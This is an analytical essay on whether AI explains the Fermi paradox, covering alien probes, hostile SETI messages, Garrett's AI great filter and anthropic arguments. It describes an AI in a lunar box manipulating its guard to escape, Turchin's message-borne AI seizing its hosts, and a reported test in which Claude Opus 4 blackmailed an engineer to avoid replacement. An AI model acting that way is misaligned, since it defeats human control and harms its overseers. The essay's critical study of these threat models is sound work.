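Humanity's survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that alien probes destroy civilisations. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that probes capable of destroying civilisations elsewhere would very likely have reached Earth already, even if they copied themselves slowly. This argument is convincing if probes have filled the Galaxy, but less so if a few wait far apart and move only when they detect a signal. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light in response to broadcasts from the 1930s could have arrived by now only if it started within about eight light-years of Earth.

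Berserkers might also fail to wipe out the probes they hunt. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) relays Robin Hanson's report of a model that treats Berserkers as predators and ordinary probes as their prey. In the model, the prey survive throughout the Galaxy in significant numbers. If that is right, Berserkers would reduce the evidence of other civilisations without removing it, and the Fermi paradox would remain.

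The idea still has defenders. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) derives it from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He argues that two civilisations that meet once, knowing nothing about each other, are in that position, so each should strike first. This holds only if striking first is the better choice, and it might not be if the attack fails or gives away the attacker's position. Ellery also updates Sagan and Newman's worry, arguing that a probe needs a capable AI to do its job and that its makers have to constrain that AI to prevent harm. By then the two literatures had merged, and his paper cites both Bostrom and Ćirković on the human lives lost by delaying expansion into space.

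### Is most intelligence artificial?

Tipler's machines were about as intelligent as people and still obeyed a biological species. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, thought that anyone reasoning about timescales of millions of years should go further, and in 2003 he proposed in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* that the universe may be largely postbiological. He starts from what he calls the Intelligence Principle. As Ellery explains it, a technical culture keeps evolving to increase its knowledge, and in a species that lasts long enough this may lead from biological brains to machines. Ellery cites an estimate that the median age of extraterrestrial civilisations is 1.7 billion years, which would be ample time for that change.

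Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, gave a shorter version in *Acta Astronautica* in 2010. A species becomes detectable when it invents radio, and if humanity is any guide, it invents thinking machines within a few centuries. If the gap is 200 years and the machines then last a million years, someone who detects the species at a random moment has about one chance in 5,000 of finding it in its biological phase. Shostak concluded that SETI should look beyond Earth-like planets to places where machines would find plenty of energy and matter.

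The argument can hold even if only a few species build such machines, because long-lived machines could outnumber short-lived biological civilisations at any given time. But the machines would have to last and keep doing things that a telescope can detect, and nobody knows whether they would. Dick and Shostak describe the machines as successors and weren't giving a warning. Their argument doesn't require the machines to have killed their makers.

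In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, Alex De Visscher (2020), a chemical engineer in Montreal, makes numerical estimates using two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligence and one for artificial. He gives each factor a range and has a computer draw random values from these ranges 100,000 times.

Most of his ranges come from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on the Fermi paradox. For instance, star formation ranges from 1 to 100 stars a year, and the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence ranges from 0.001 to 1, with every tenfold step equally likely. He uses a very wide distribution, with a median of about 0.13, for the fraction of planets on which life appears. The probability that an intelligent species learns to communicate across space lies between 0.01 and 1. He squares that number to get the probability that the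 species builds an AI that can do so, which treats building the AI as a second step with the same probability as the first. Lifetimes range from 100 years to 10 billion. In his base case, the median is 1,000 years for biological intelligence and a million years for artificial intelligence.

He then asks which kind dominates the Galaxy:

| Median lifetimes | Biological | Artificial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
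| 1,000 years biological, 1 million artificial | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years for both | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| 1,000 years biological, 100 million artificial | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

Across the whole observable universe, artificial intelligence prevails over biological intelligence more than 99 per cent of the time in all three cases. Even when De Visscher made the origin of life so improbable that 95 per cent of simulated galaxies were empty, artificial intelligence prevailed in 3.5 per cent of them and biological intelligence in 1.5 per cent.

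Much of the apparent robustness of these results comes from how De Visscher classifies the simulated galaxies. He counts a galaxy as artificial whenever it contains more than one artificial intelligence, however many biological civilisations it also contains. With equal lifetimes, the median galaxy has about 68 biological intelligences and 0.7 artificial ones, yet 48 per cent of galaxies count as artificial and 29 per cent as biological. He defends the rule by arguing that machines would spread orders of magnitude faster than their makers. That may be true, but it assumes most of what the simulation was supposed to show.

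His explanation of the silence is also hard to reconcile with his estimate. The equation counts detectable intelligences, and he finds that they are probably numerous. Yet he suggests that astronomers see nothing because these machines are efficient, have no interest in humanity and leave no detectable footprint. If he replied that the machines can signal but don't bother to, L should count only the years in which they do signal, and he would have to shorten the long lifetimes he gives AI.

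De Visscher imagines an AI whose makers tell it to maximise their species' chance of survival. He reasons that it would also try to preserve itself and become more intelligent, since both would help it do this. These are two of Bostrom's instrumental goals, but De Visscher cites neither Bostrom nor Omohundro. He compares the goals with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and for the runaway improvement of AI he cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge. He may have worked the point out for himself or absorbed it from general discussion. His conclusion is much less alarming than Bostrom's, because he expects his AI to regard a strange biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, while Bostrom thinks such a species could be both.

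### Could a message be dangerous?

In 1961, a year after Frank Drake's first search for signals, the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. In the series, scientists receive instructions for a computer, build it, and find that it is trying to take over. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, wrote a novel on a similar theme with Nancy Carrigan, which the magazine *Analog* serialised in 1970. He later argued that the danger was real, first at a 2002 conference and then in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006.

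Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) sets out Carrigan's reasoning. Sending large amounts of information between stars is cheap even with present technology. He estimated that an education through graduate school would take 1 to 10 gigabytes, and a desktop operating system about one. A message could therefore be far too long for anyone to work out its purpose before a computer had processed it. He wanted SETI researchers to quarantine signals. A newspaper report reposted on the Information Security News mailing list adds that he was especially unhappy about the Berkeley project that sent its data to volunteers' computers worldwide.

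Computer specialists were unimpressed by the idea of an alien computer virus. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2005), in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called it the most bizarre threat of its kind to date. In December 2005 the SETI League, a membership organisation for amateurs, publicised a rebuttal by one of its members, Marcus Leech. A virus has to exploit a flaw in a particular program on a particular kind of machine, and the senders have never seen either. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech assumes they know a great deal, including that humans use binary code and group it in bytes. Even so, he calculates that gaining control of the receiving program would take about 10^17 attempts, or 80 million years of transmission. Doing harm with it would also take a working program of perhaps 800 bytes in an unknown machine language. He put the overall chance of success per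 attempt at around 1 in 10^2008. He overestimated the number of possible 800-byte sequences, which is nearer 10^1927 than the 10^2000 he gives, but the corrected chance is still negligible.

That argument rules out the virus, but not a message that explains how to build or simulate a computer and then supplies a program for it. The receivers would do the translating, so the senders wouldn't need to know about human machines, as Leech's senders would. They would only need to know that somebody will be curious. A commenter on Centauri Dreams raised this possibility in January 2006 and called it a Trojan horse. Another commenter, the author of the story "The Hydrogen Wall", had already written about messages that were themselves AIs.

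The Russian writer Alexey Turchin built the most elaborate version. He posted a first English draft, *Is SETI Dangerous?* (2008), and the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published the full argument a decade later. According to IEET's *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, he has translated Bostrom and Yudkowsky into Russian. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin (2018) imagines a bright beacon that draws astronomers to a weaker signal. The weaker signal contains lessons in pictures, a description of a simple computer, a reason to build it (such as a cure for every disease or power over rival nations) and the code to run on it. The program then takes over and uses the solar system to send the same message onwards.

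Turchin argues that natural selection would make such messages common. Humanity spends less than a million dollars a year on signalling to aliens, roughly a hundred-millionth of its resources. A civilisation that the program had taken over would spend nearly all of its resources on signalling. Turchin estimates that one such civilisation would produce as many signals as ten million others. Most messages would then be dangerous even if nearly all civilisations were kind.

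But the same ratio should make infected civilisations very easy to detect, and astronomers have detected none. Turchin himself notes that strong selection should fill the sky with competing signals, which we don't see. His scenario also needs civilisations that are close enough to send us data but too far away to travel here. If their ships can approach the speed of light, the aliens arrive almost as soon as their message. He is left with two narrow cases, in which either interstellar travel is impossible or civilisations the size of galaxies lie about 100 million light-years apart. He concedes that the combination is improbable and that the risk may be minor, but defends precautions because the harm could be extinction.

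SETI's declaration of principles asks discoverers to share a confirmed detection openly. Turchin would instead keep a message's source and content secret, forbid anyone to run code from it, use satellites to jam dangerous signals, and preferably delay the search until humanity has its own superintelligent AI. When he raised the risk with Shostak, Shostak said he knew about it and didn't consider it serious.

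Turchin also allows that running the program could be wise. He reasons that if 99 per cent of young civilisations perish and a downloaded AI has an even chance of saving its hosts, running it raises their chance of survival from 1 to 50 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but an even chance is hard to reconcile with his claim that selection makes most messages hostile.

The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned considered quarantining a message from space in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018). They argue that even a scientific text may be code, since the typesetting language TeX can run any computation, and that a compressed message needs a program to unpack it. They then suppose that the message is an AI, and that its receivers run it in a box on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for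 cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, and tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. News leaks out, and people on Earth campaign for the AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out.

The last step works only if the chance of escape doesn't shrink too quickly. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century. If its keepers learn from experience and halve the risk every year, the total stays below 2 per cent for ever. They can also stop after a month. The argument is better at explaining why people might not want to stop, and there is a little evidence for that part. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

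Hippke and Learned say in their abstract that a risk-averse receiver would have to destroy a complex message. In their last sentence they strongly encourage people to read it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, but they estimate neither. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complained that many writers on contact assume a scenario that suits their hopes and fears. The complaint applies to most of this literature.

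In 2026 there were still no rules for handling such a message. Michael Garrett, who is leading the revision of SETI's declaration, told Cooper that the concern is legitimate. The new draft covers it only indirectly, in a request to store data safely. Garrett also pointed out that an alien language model might teach people a great deal. In *Malware from Space*, Schneier (2018) thought humanity was more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs than by space malware.

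Hippke and Learned cite Carrigan, a physicist writing for SETI researchers, on the need to decontaminate a message. For the claim that a clever AI will talk its way out of any confinement, they rely chiefly on a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and for the possibility of extinction they cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Turchin takes from Yudkowsky the idea of a small program that rapidly improves itself, and thanks him for his criticism. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the AI-risk authors who spoke at Gothenburg, later cited Hippke and Learned in turn. The astronomy section of his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their statement that "no safety procedure exists to contain all threats". The part of their argument about AI had come from his own field, so the quotation is not independent support for his case from astronomers, though a reader might take it that way.

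## Could AI explain why we see no other civilisations?

Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer leading the revision of SETI's declaration of principles, has proposed that AI could explain why we have detected no other civilisations. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024), he argues that civilisations build dangerous AI before they can settle a second planet, and that almost all of them collapse within about 200 years of becoming detectable.

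### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy and that they all invent AI early. He describes two ways AI could end them. In the first, which doesn't require superintelligence, rival groups build AI into their weapons and into defence decisions that leave no time for reflection. A conflict escalates much faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the civilisation and its machines. In the second, a superintelligence no longer needs its makers and sees them as a nuisance that uses up energy and space. It could get rid of them with an engineered virus, for example. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because he can't see what an AI would gain from a slow, fragile partner that is hard to maintain.

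A civilisation spread over several planets would be harder to destroy. If one settlement lost control of its AI, the others could learn from the disaster, and developers could test risky systems on a remote outpost. But Garrett thinks AI improves too quickly for civilisations to get that far. AI depends mostly on computing and data, whereas settlers have to deal with energy, materials, their own bodies and a hostile environment. He cites predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but thinks a self-sustaining settlement on another planet would take many decades and possibly centuries. He expects AI to advance faster than settlement in every civilisation.

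From this he gets a value for L of 100 to 200 years, which he puts into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors (star formation, planets, habitable planets) multiply to about 0.1 a year, which he regards as fairly well established. For the next three factors, covering life, intelligence and technology, he takes another 0.1. He calls this value optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The result is

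N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

so the Galaxy contains one detectable civilisation at a time if L is 100 years, and two if L is 200. Present radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so with so few senders it's no surprise that surveys have found nothing. Garrett concludes that humanity urgently needs strict global regulation of AI, although he also calls regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve".

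He cites two earlier works that connect AI with the Fermi paradox. One is Michael Bennett's 2021 conference paper on compression and superintelligence, which offers an explanation that doesn't require civilisations to die out. Bennett suggested that a very intelligent sender would compress its signals so thoroughly that they would look like random noise to us.

The other, Mark Bailey's 2023 preprint, is much closer to Garrett's argument. It was one of the unconnected documents in Jehn and colleagues' search. Bailey, who was writing for intelligence analysts, objected to putting the filter in the distant past because that would make Earth a rare exception. This would contradict the Copernican principle, Sagan's assumption that Earth is probably nothing special. But the principle applies only to a place picked at random, and observers can find themselves only on planets where they can exist.

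### What the silence can show

Garrett derives his value for L from his scenario, by estimating how long AI takes to become dangerous and how long settlement takes. He then checks the value against the surveys and finds no contradiction, but a very wide range of other values would also be consistent with them.

Suppose the factors for life, intelligence and technology multiply to one in a million instead of 0.1. N is then one ten-millionth of L, so if civilisations last 100,000 years, N is 0.01 and there is about a 99 per cent chance that the Galaxy contains none at any given moment. These civilisations last at least 500 times longer than Garrett's, yet there are fewer of them to detect than in his scenario. Garrett himself says that biologists' estimates allow for such numbers, so the silence gives no particular reason to believe that L is short.

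The surveys can't establish a short L even if Garrett's optimistic factors are right. With those factors and an L of 10,000 years, there would be 100 civilisations in the Galaxy now. If they were spread evenly over its disc, they would typically be several thousand light-years from their nearest neighbours. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites estimates that a listener could detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 60 light-years away, and a special transmission like the Arecibo message from somewhere between 100 and 4,800 light-years away. We could therefore easily have missed all 100 civilisations, as Garrett more or less grants when he writes that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars.

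A bigger problem with his argument is that N counts only the civilisations that exist now, not those that existed earlier. If the factors before L multiply to 0.01, a new civilisation appears every hundred years. At a constant rate, that makes 100 million over ten billion years. The rate can't have been constant, since planets need heavy elements that early stars had to make first, and evolution took billions of years on Earth. But reducing the total by 99 per cent still leaves a million.

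Once a dead civilisation's last signals have passed Earth, we can no longer detect them. But a machine that began to spread through the Galaxy a billion years ago should still be spreading, or should at least have left traces. So almost none of those 100 million civilisations can have produced a visible machine successor or escaped to other stars themselves. We would expect fewer than one exception in the whole history of the Galaxy only if each civilisation's chance of being one were below one in 100 million.

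The relative speed of AI and space technology does not yield a number like that. Some species would presumably evolve with a second habitable planet nearby, be better at rockets than at computers, or be unusually cautious. If 1 per cent of civilisations settled another planet in time, a million would have had the protection that Garrett recommends.

A second planet may not offer much protection against a hostile superintelligence. Distance helps against a war or a virus, but a superintelligence that wanted its makers dead could follow them to Mars. Garrett writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread throughout the Galaxy.

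### The expansion objection

That concession brings back the expansion objection, which people worried about AI had been making on blogs for more than a decade before Garrett's paper.

In *SIA doomsday* (March 2010), Katja Grace argued that a large part of the Great Filter probably still lies ahead of humanity. Hanson showed how much this would reduce humanity's chances in *Beware future filters* (November 2010). Astronomers can see more than 10^20 stars, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must reduce a star's chance of producing one by at least twenty factors of ten. If just a tenth of the filter, or two factors of ten, is still to come, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever spreading visibly.

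In another post, Hanson remarked in parentheses that the coming disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". By December 2012 Gregory Lewis had developed this remark into a full argument in a LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which he put on his own site in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis's post is a clear early statement of the objection, but he credited Grace with a much more thorough discussion a couple of years before, so the objection goes back to about 2010.

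Lewis argued that two popular beliefs are in tension. The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should believe that an expanding AI is the main danger, because many civilisations would already have reached that danger and we see none of their machines. Someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should think that few civilisations got as far as ours.

In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether anybody had ever used hostile AI to explain the Fermi paradox, and called the idea "pretty absurd on its face". Another searched and found many refutations but no one who had proposed it, until a third pointed to the futurist George Dvorsky and a line in Wikipedia. Somebody writing as a member of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, said that people there had never believed it. The idea appeared in *Acta Astronautica* twelve years later.

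We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much the objection proves. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives even odds to intelligent life being rare (no earlier civilisations in the Galaxy) or common (a great many). Suppose also that AI turns out the same way everywhere, including here, and that the four outcomes in the table start out equally likely. If life is rare, the sky will be silent whatever AI does. If life is common, the sky will certainly be silent when nothing spreads, but we assume only a 1 per cent chance of silence when something does. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by the chance of silence under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

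| Outcome of AI | Before looking | After seeing silence | After silence, if life is certainly common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys its makers and spreads | 25% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Destroys its makers and does not spread | 25% | 33% | 49.5% |
| Makers survive and spread | 25% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Makers survive and stay at home | 25% | 33% | 49.5% |

The probability that AI destroys its makers is 50 per cent in every column. The probability of spreading falls both for machines that killed their makers and for thriving settlers, since the two might look much the same from a thousand light-years away. The probability that life is rare rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

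Lewis's conclusion requires also assuming that deadly AIs are more likely to spread than makers who survive. That's plausible, because in most versions of the argument an AI kills people while acquiring resources. If deadly AIs spread 90 per cent of the time and surviving civilisations 50 per cent, silence lowers the probability that AI destroys its makers from 50 to 42 per cent, or to 18 per cent if life is certainly common. So Lewis was right about the direction of the effect, but it is modest for anyone who thinks life may well be rare.

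If life is rare, the silence gives no reassurance about AI, because no civilisation before us has faced it. Lewis also recognised this, and allowed that a planet might have a one in a googol chance (a one followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life had a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of AI.

Grace would have been closer to the last column. Her argument used the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. A universe full of civilisations at our stage contains far more observers in our position than a universe with one, so the rule counts heavily against life being rare. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore find the silence quite informative about AI, while others can explain it by saying that we are probably alone.

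Several commenters tried to answer the objection by supposing that the machines travel at almost the speed of light. At 99.9 per cent of that speed, a machine that crossed the whole Galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure. Hardly any civilisation would see the machines coming, so those that still survived would see an empty sky. This explains why survivors see nothing, but not why any survive so late in the Galaxy's history. If such machines were common, they would have taken over most of the Galaxy long ago, and most of the civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived billions of years before us.

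### Can an AI kill its makers and then stay put?

Garrett's war scenario avoids the expansion objection best, because neither the machines nor the people survive. But the war has to happen early, while the machines still depend on their makers. Commenting on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), Turchin noted that an AI might have launched self-copying probes before it crashed.

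AI also plays a smaller part in the war scenario than Garrett's title suggests. The deaths come from nuclear weapons, while AI speeds up the decision to use them and makes it worse. Survivors are another difficulty, because a war that ended a civilisation would not necessarily kill every member of the species. Even if the survivors needed 10,000 years to rebuild, that would be very short on a galactic timescale. They could keep rebuilding until they either died out or got past the danger.

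A superintelligence might also stay at home because its goals require nothing from elsewhere. One of Lewis's commenters imagined an AI with orders to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible until the Sun dies. It wires a constant stream of pleasure into every brain, blows up the Sun, and switches itself off, its task complete. Another commenter replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would send out probes to make sure that the Sun stayed dead and that no passing alien repaired it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser raises the same problem. The reply is correct for a machine that keeps trying to make success more certain, but not for one that stops when success is likely enough. Nobody knows which kind alien engineers would tend to build, and this could explain why we see no other civilisations only if nearly all of their machines were of the second kind.

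Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio have a more general reason to expect that machines would not spread through space. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they suggested, much as Dick and Shostak had, that biological intelligence may be a brief phase. Natural selection favoured aggression in our ancestors, but it would not act on machines that design their successors. Their evolution therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", a line that *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes.

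This is a reasonable point about a typical machine. But selection acts on anything that copies itself with differences that affect how many copies it makes, whether or not it is biological. As with Sagan and Newman's prudent civilisations, a single exception would be enough, and after ten million years nearly all the machines in the Galaxy would be its descendants.

*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* raises another objection, that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. The post concludes that either such AIs destroy themselves along with their creators, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. The objection has less force against Rees and Livio, whose machines may simply have outlived their makers, than against anyone who uses those peaceful machines to defend Garrett's second scenario. Even then, an AI might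 kill its makers for a local reason, such as to avoid being switched off, without being hostile to anyone else.

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that AI could prevent expansion without harming anyone. According to Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Popov expects complex civilisations to hand more and more of their big decisions to AI. If they want to settle the Galaxy mostly for prestige and romance, a rational AI will advise against it. The argument has some merit, and the economics of a Mars colony may support it. But whether expansion is rational depends on a civilisation's goals. Popov's explanation therefore requires every civilisation to have goals that expansion doesn't serve, and to follow its AI's advice.

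Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna with a doctorate in mathematical economics, accepts that AI would discourage civilisations from claiming territory and building empires, but thinks it would encourage them to keep backups elsewhere, because a civilisation on one planet, or around one star, can lose everything at once. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in about nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, the total would reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

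He writes the decision as an inequality, pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on surviving, and c is the cost of the programme. Because c is so tiny, almost any p and V satisfy the inequality. It leaves out the chance that the backups would work, which could also be tiny, but some civilisations would still think the probes worth sending.

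Ivliev expects these probes to be small and mostly dormant and to avoid inhabited planets, so telescopes would miss them. He still thinks at least some should have turned up in or near the Solar System, and infers from their absence that no old civilisation capable of sending them ever arose within reach of us. He therefore doesn't argue that AIs could have spread all over the Galaxy unnoticed, though that looks like a good reply to the expansion objection. He thinks the filter probably comes before a civilisation can run self-extending industry in space, and that the difficulty of controlling AI may be part of it.

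He admits that a small, inactive object would be very hard to find and that searches for alien artefacts in the Solar System remain underdeveloped, so not having found one isn't yet good evidence of anything. He also argues against Popov that civilisations differ too much for all of them to refuse to expand. By the same reasoning, they differ too much for all of them to expand quietly, and at least one would build something enormous. The possibility of quiet expansion therefore weakens the evidence from telescopes without cancelling it.

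Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as the filter. In his model, the human population falls to 10 million around 2550 and 10,000 around 3000 if global fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman. He thinks the same thing happens to intelligent species everywhere. Machines would take over more and more of the work. Dougan reverses the expansion objection by inferring, from the fact that we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy, that they never become conscious and remain tools that stop when their last owner dies.

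The inference doesn't work. To spread, a machine needs the ability to copy itself and a goal that copying serves, and Bostrom's pi calculator could have both without having any experiences. We would also see no other civilisations if machines often became conscious but no one in our Galaxy had survived long enough to build any. A filter based on low birth rates has the usual weakness that a single subculture that likes large families will eventually outnumber everyone else.

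### Does the silence need an explanation?

Much of this debate assumes that we should have seen other civilisations, which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord deny. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, part of the community that had done most to spread the argument about AI catastrophe. Their paper nonetheless undermines a point that astronomers were about to offer in support of that argument, that AI could explain why we see no other civilisations.

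"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that it is a mistake to estimate the chance of intelligent life by multiplying best guesses. In its example, there are nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying them gives a one in a billion chance of intelligent life per star. By this method, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average and only about a 4 in 10^44 chance of having none, so finding it empty would be astonishing.

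Drawing each factor at random from its range instead, and multiplying the results, still gives an average of 100 civilisations, but that average comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies. The galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the draws, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. An empty galaxy should therefore not be surprising.

They did the same for the real Drake equation in two ways. First they randomly combined the values that earlier writers had proposed for each factor. This gave a 30 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe, even though most of those writers were optimists. Then they used their own ranges. The most important was for the origin of life, where they thought the uncertainty ran to hundreds of orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much of the chemistry has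 to happen by chance. With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 52 per cent.

They went on to ask how much different kinds of silence should change these numbers:

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1,000,000 years |
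| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 years |
| Nobody within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in surveys of other galaxies | 66% | 54% | 900,000 years |
| No settlement has ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 1,000,000 years |

The last column, the important one for Garrett's argument, shows that the silence barely changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, and never cuts it by much more than half. Nearly all the adjustment goes to the estimate for the origin of life, because that was the most uncertain. When any of several factors could explain a low product, the evidence mainly lowers the estimate of the one that might be extremely small. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival.

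The width of Sandberg and colleagues' range for the origin of life is debatable. They support it partly by analogy with a protein finding its folded shape by random search, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, and early chemistry may also have had shortcuts. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a pessimistic guess, because they centred the range on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and making it ten billion times more generous has little effect. They also treated the factors as independent. Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that strong enough correlations between factors can affect the Great Filter argument, but the effect was modest in the two cases that Sandberg and colleagues tried.

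A defender of Garrett would have a better objection to the last row of the table. Its formula depends on how many civilisations have ever arisen, not on how long each lasted. In effect, it assumes that every civilisation goes on to settle space, which his filter is supposed to prevent. So that row isn't evidence against him, and the 99.6 per cent is too high for anyone who takes a late filter seriously.

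The starting range for L also counts against him. It runs from 100 years to 10 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely, which leaves only about a 4 per cent chance that L is between 100 and 200 years. Someone with good independent reasons to think that AI usually kills its makers should start with a much higher probability, but the argument would then rest on those reasons, which don't depend on astronomical observations.

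Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion would no longer hold if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. The discovery of independent life on Mars, which Bostrom hoped would never happen, would greatly reduce that uncertainty. Even then, a late filter could explain why we see no other civilisations only if it left no expanding machines behind.

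## What did cosmologists do with the arguments?

Grace's rule is an example of anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that observers exist only where conditions allow them. Cosmologists had used such reasoning since the 1970s to ask why the universe suits life, and by 1990 a few were using it to ask how long humanity would last. Others calculated how much of the universe a civilisation could settle and how its expansion would look from far away. Several people who wrote about AI catastrophe took part in this work, but AI appears in little of it, sometimes only as a hope or a tool.

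### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalled reasoning that he had come at a random moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of that life, with between a quarter and three quarters already gone. In that case the wall would last for between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

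*Nature* published his general rule in 1993. If something has lasted for a time tp, and tf is the time it has left, then

P(tf ≥ Y × tp) = 1 / (1 + Y)

If Y is 39, there is a 1 in 40 chance that it will last more than another 39 times its present age, and an equal chance that it will end within a further 1/39 of its present age. That leaves a 95 per cent chance that its remaining time falls between those limits. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave the species, with 95 per cent confidence, at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

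The dangers Gott named in 1997 were climate change, nuclear war, asteroids, comets and epidemics. He rejected the hope that computers would lead to intelligent machines that carry on humanity's line for a billion years. If they did, nearly all the observers in that line would live after the discovery of computers, so Gott told anyone with this hope to ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

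In *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, the physicist Raphael Bousso (2015) went further and concluded that humanity will probably die out within a million years, and that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines is very unlikely to replace it. He added that we can't infer from this reasoning whether AI will be what kills us. His argument applies to machines only if they count as observers, in which case it makes a superintelligence that fills the Galaxy less likely, along with every other grand future.

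The physicist Carlton Caves explained a serious flaw in Gott's rule in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He grants that if you pick something in progress without knowing its age, it is equally likely to be at any point in its life. But to forecast how long it will last once you know its age, you should start from what you already believed about how long such things last, and rule out any lifetime shorter than that age. In December 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

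Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper came out. The 36 that had closed by 1997 all closed within the predicted range. Caves accepts this result, because the rule works on average for a batch chosen without regard to age. But it fails for a particular old dog, because people know roughly how long dogs live. In *Space Longevity*, Gott also cited as support that human spaceflight had lasted more than ten months after his 1993 forecast, but the chance of that under the rule was 97.5 per cent, and almost anyone would have put it about as high.

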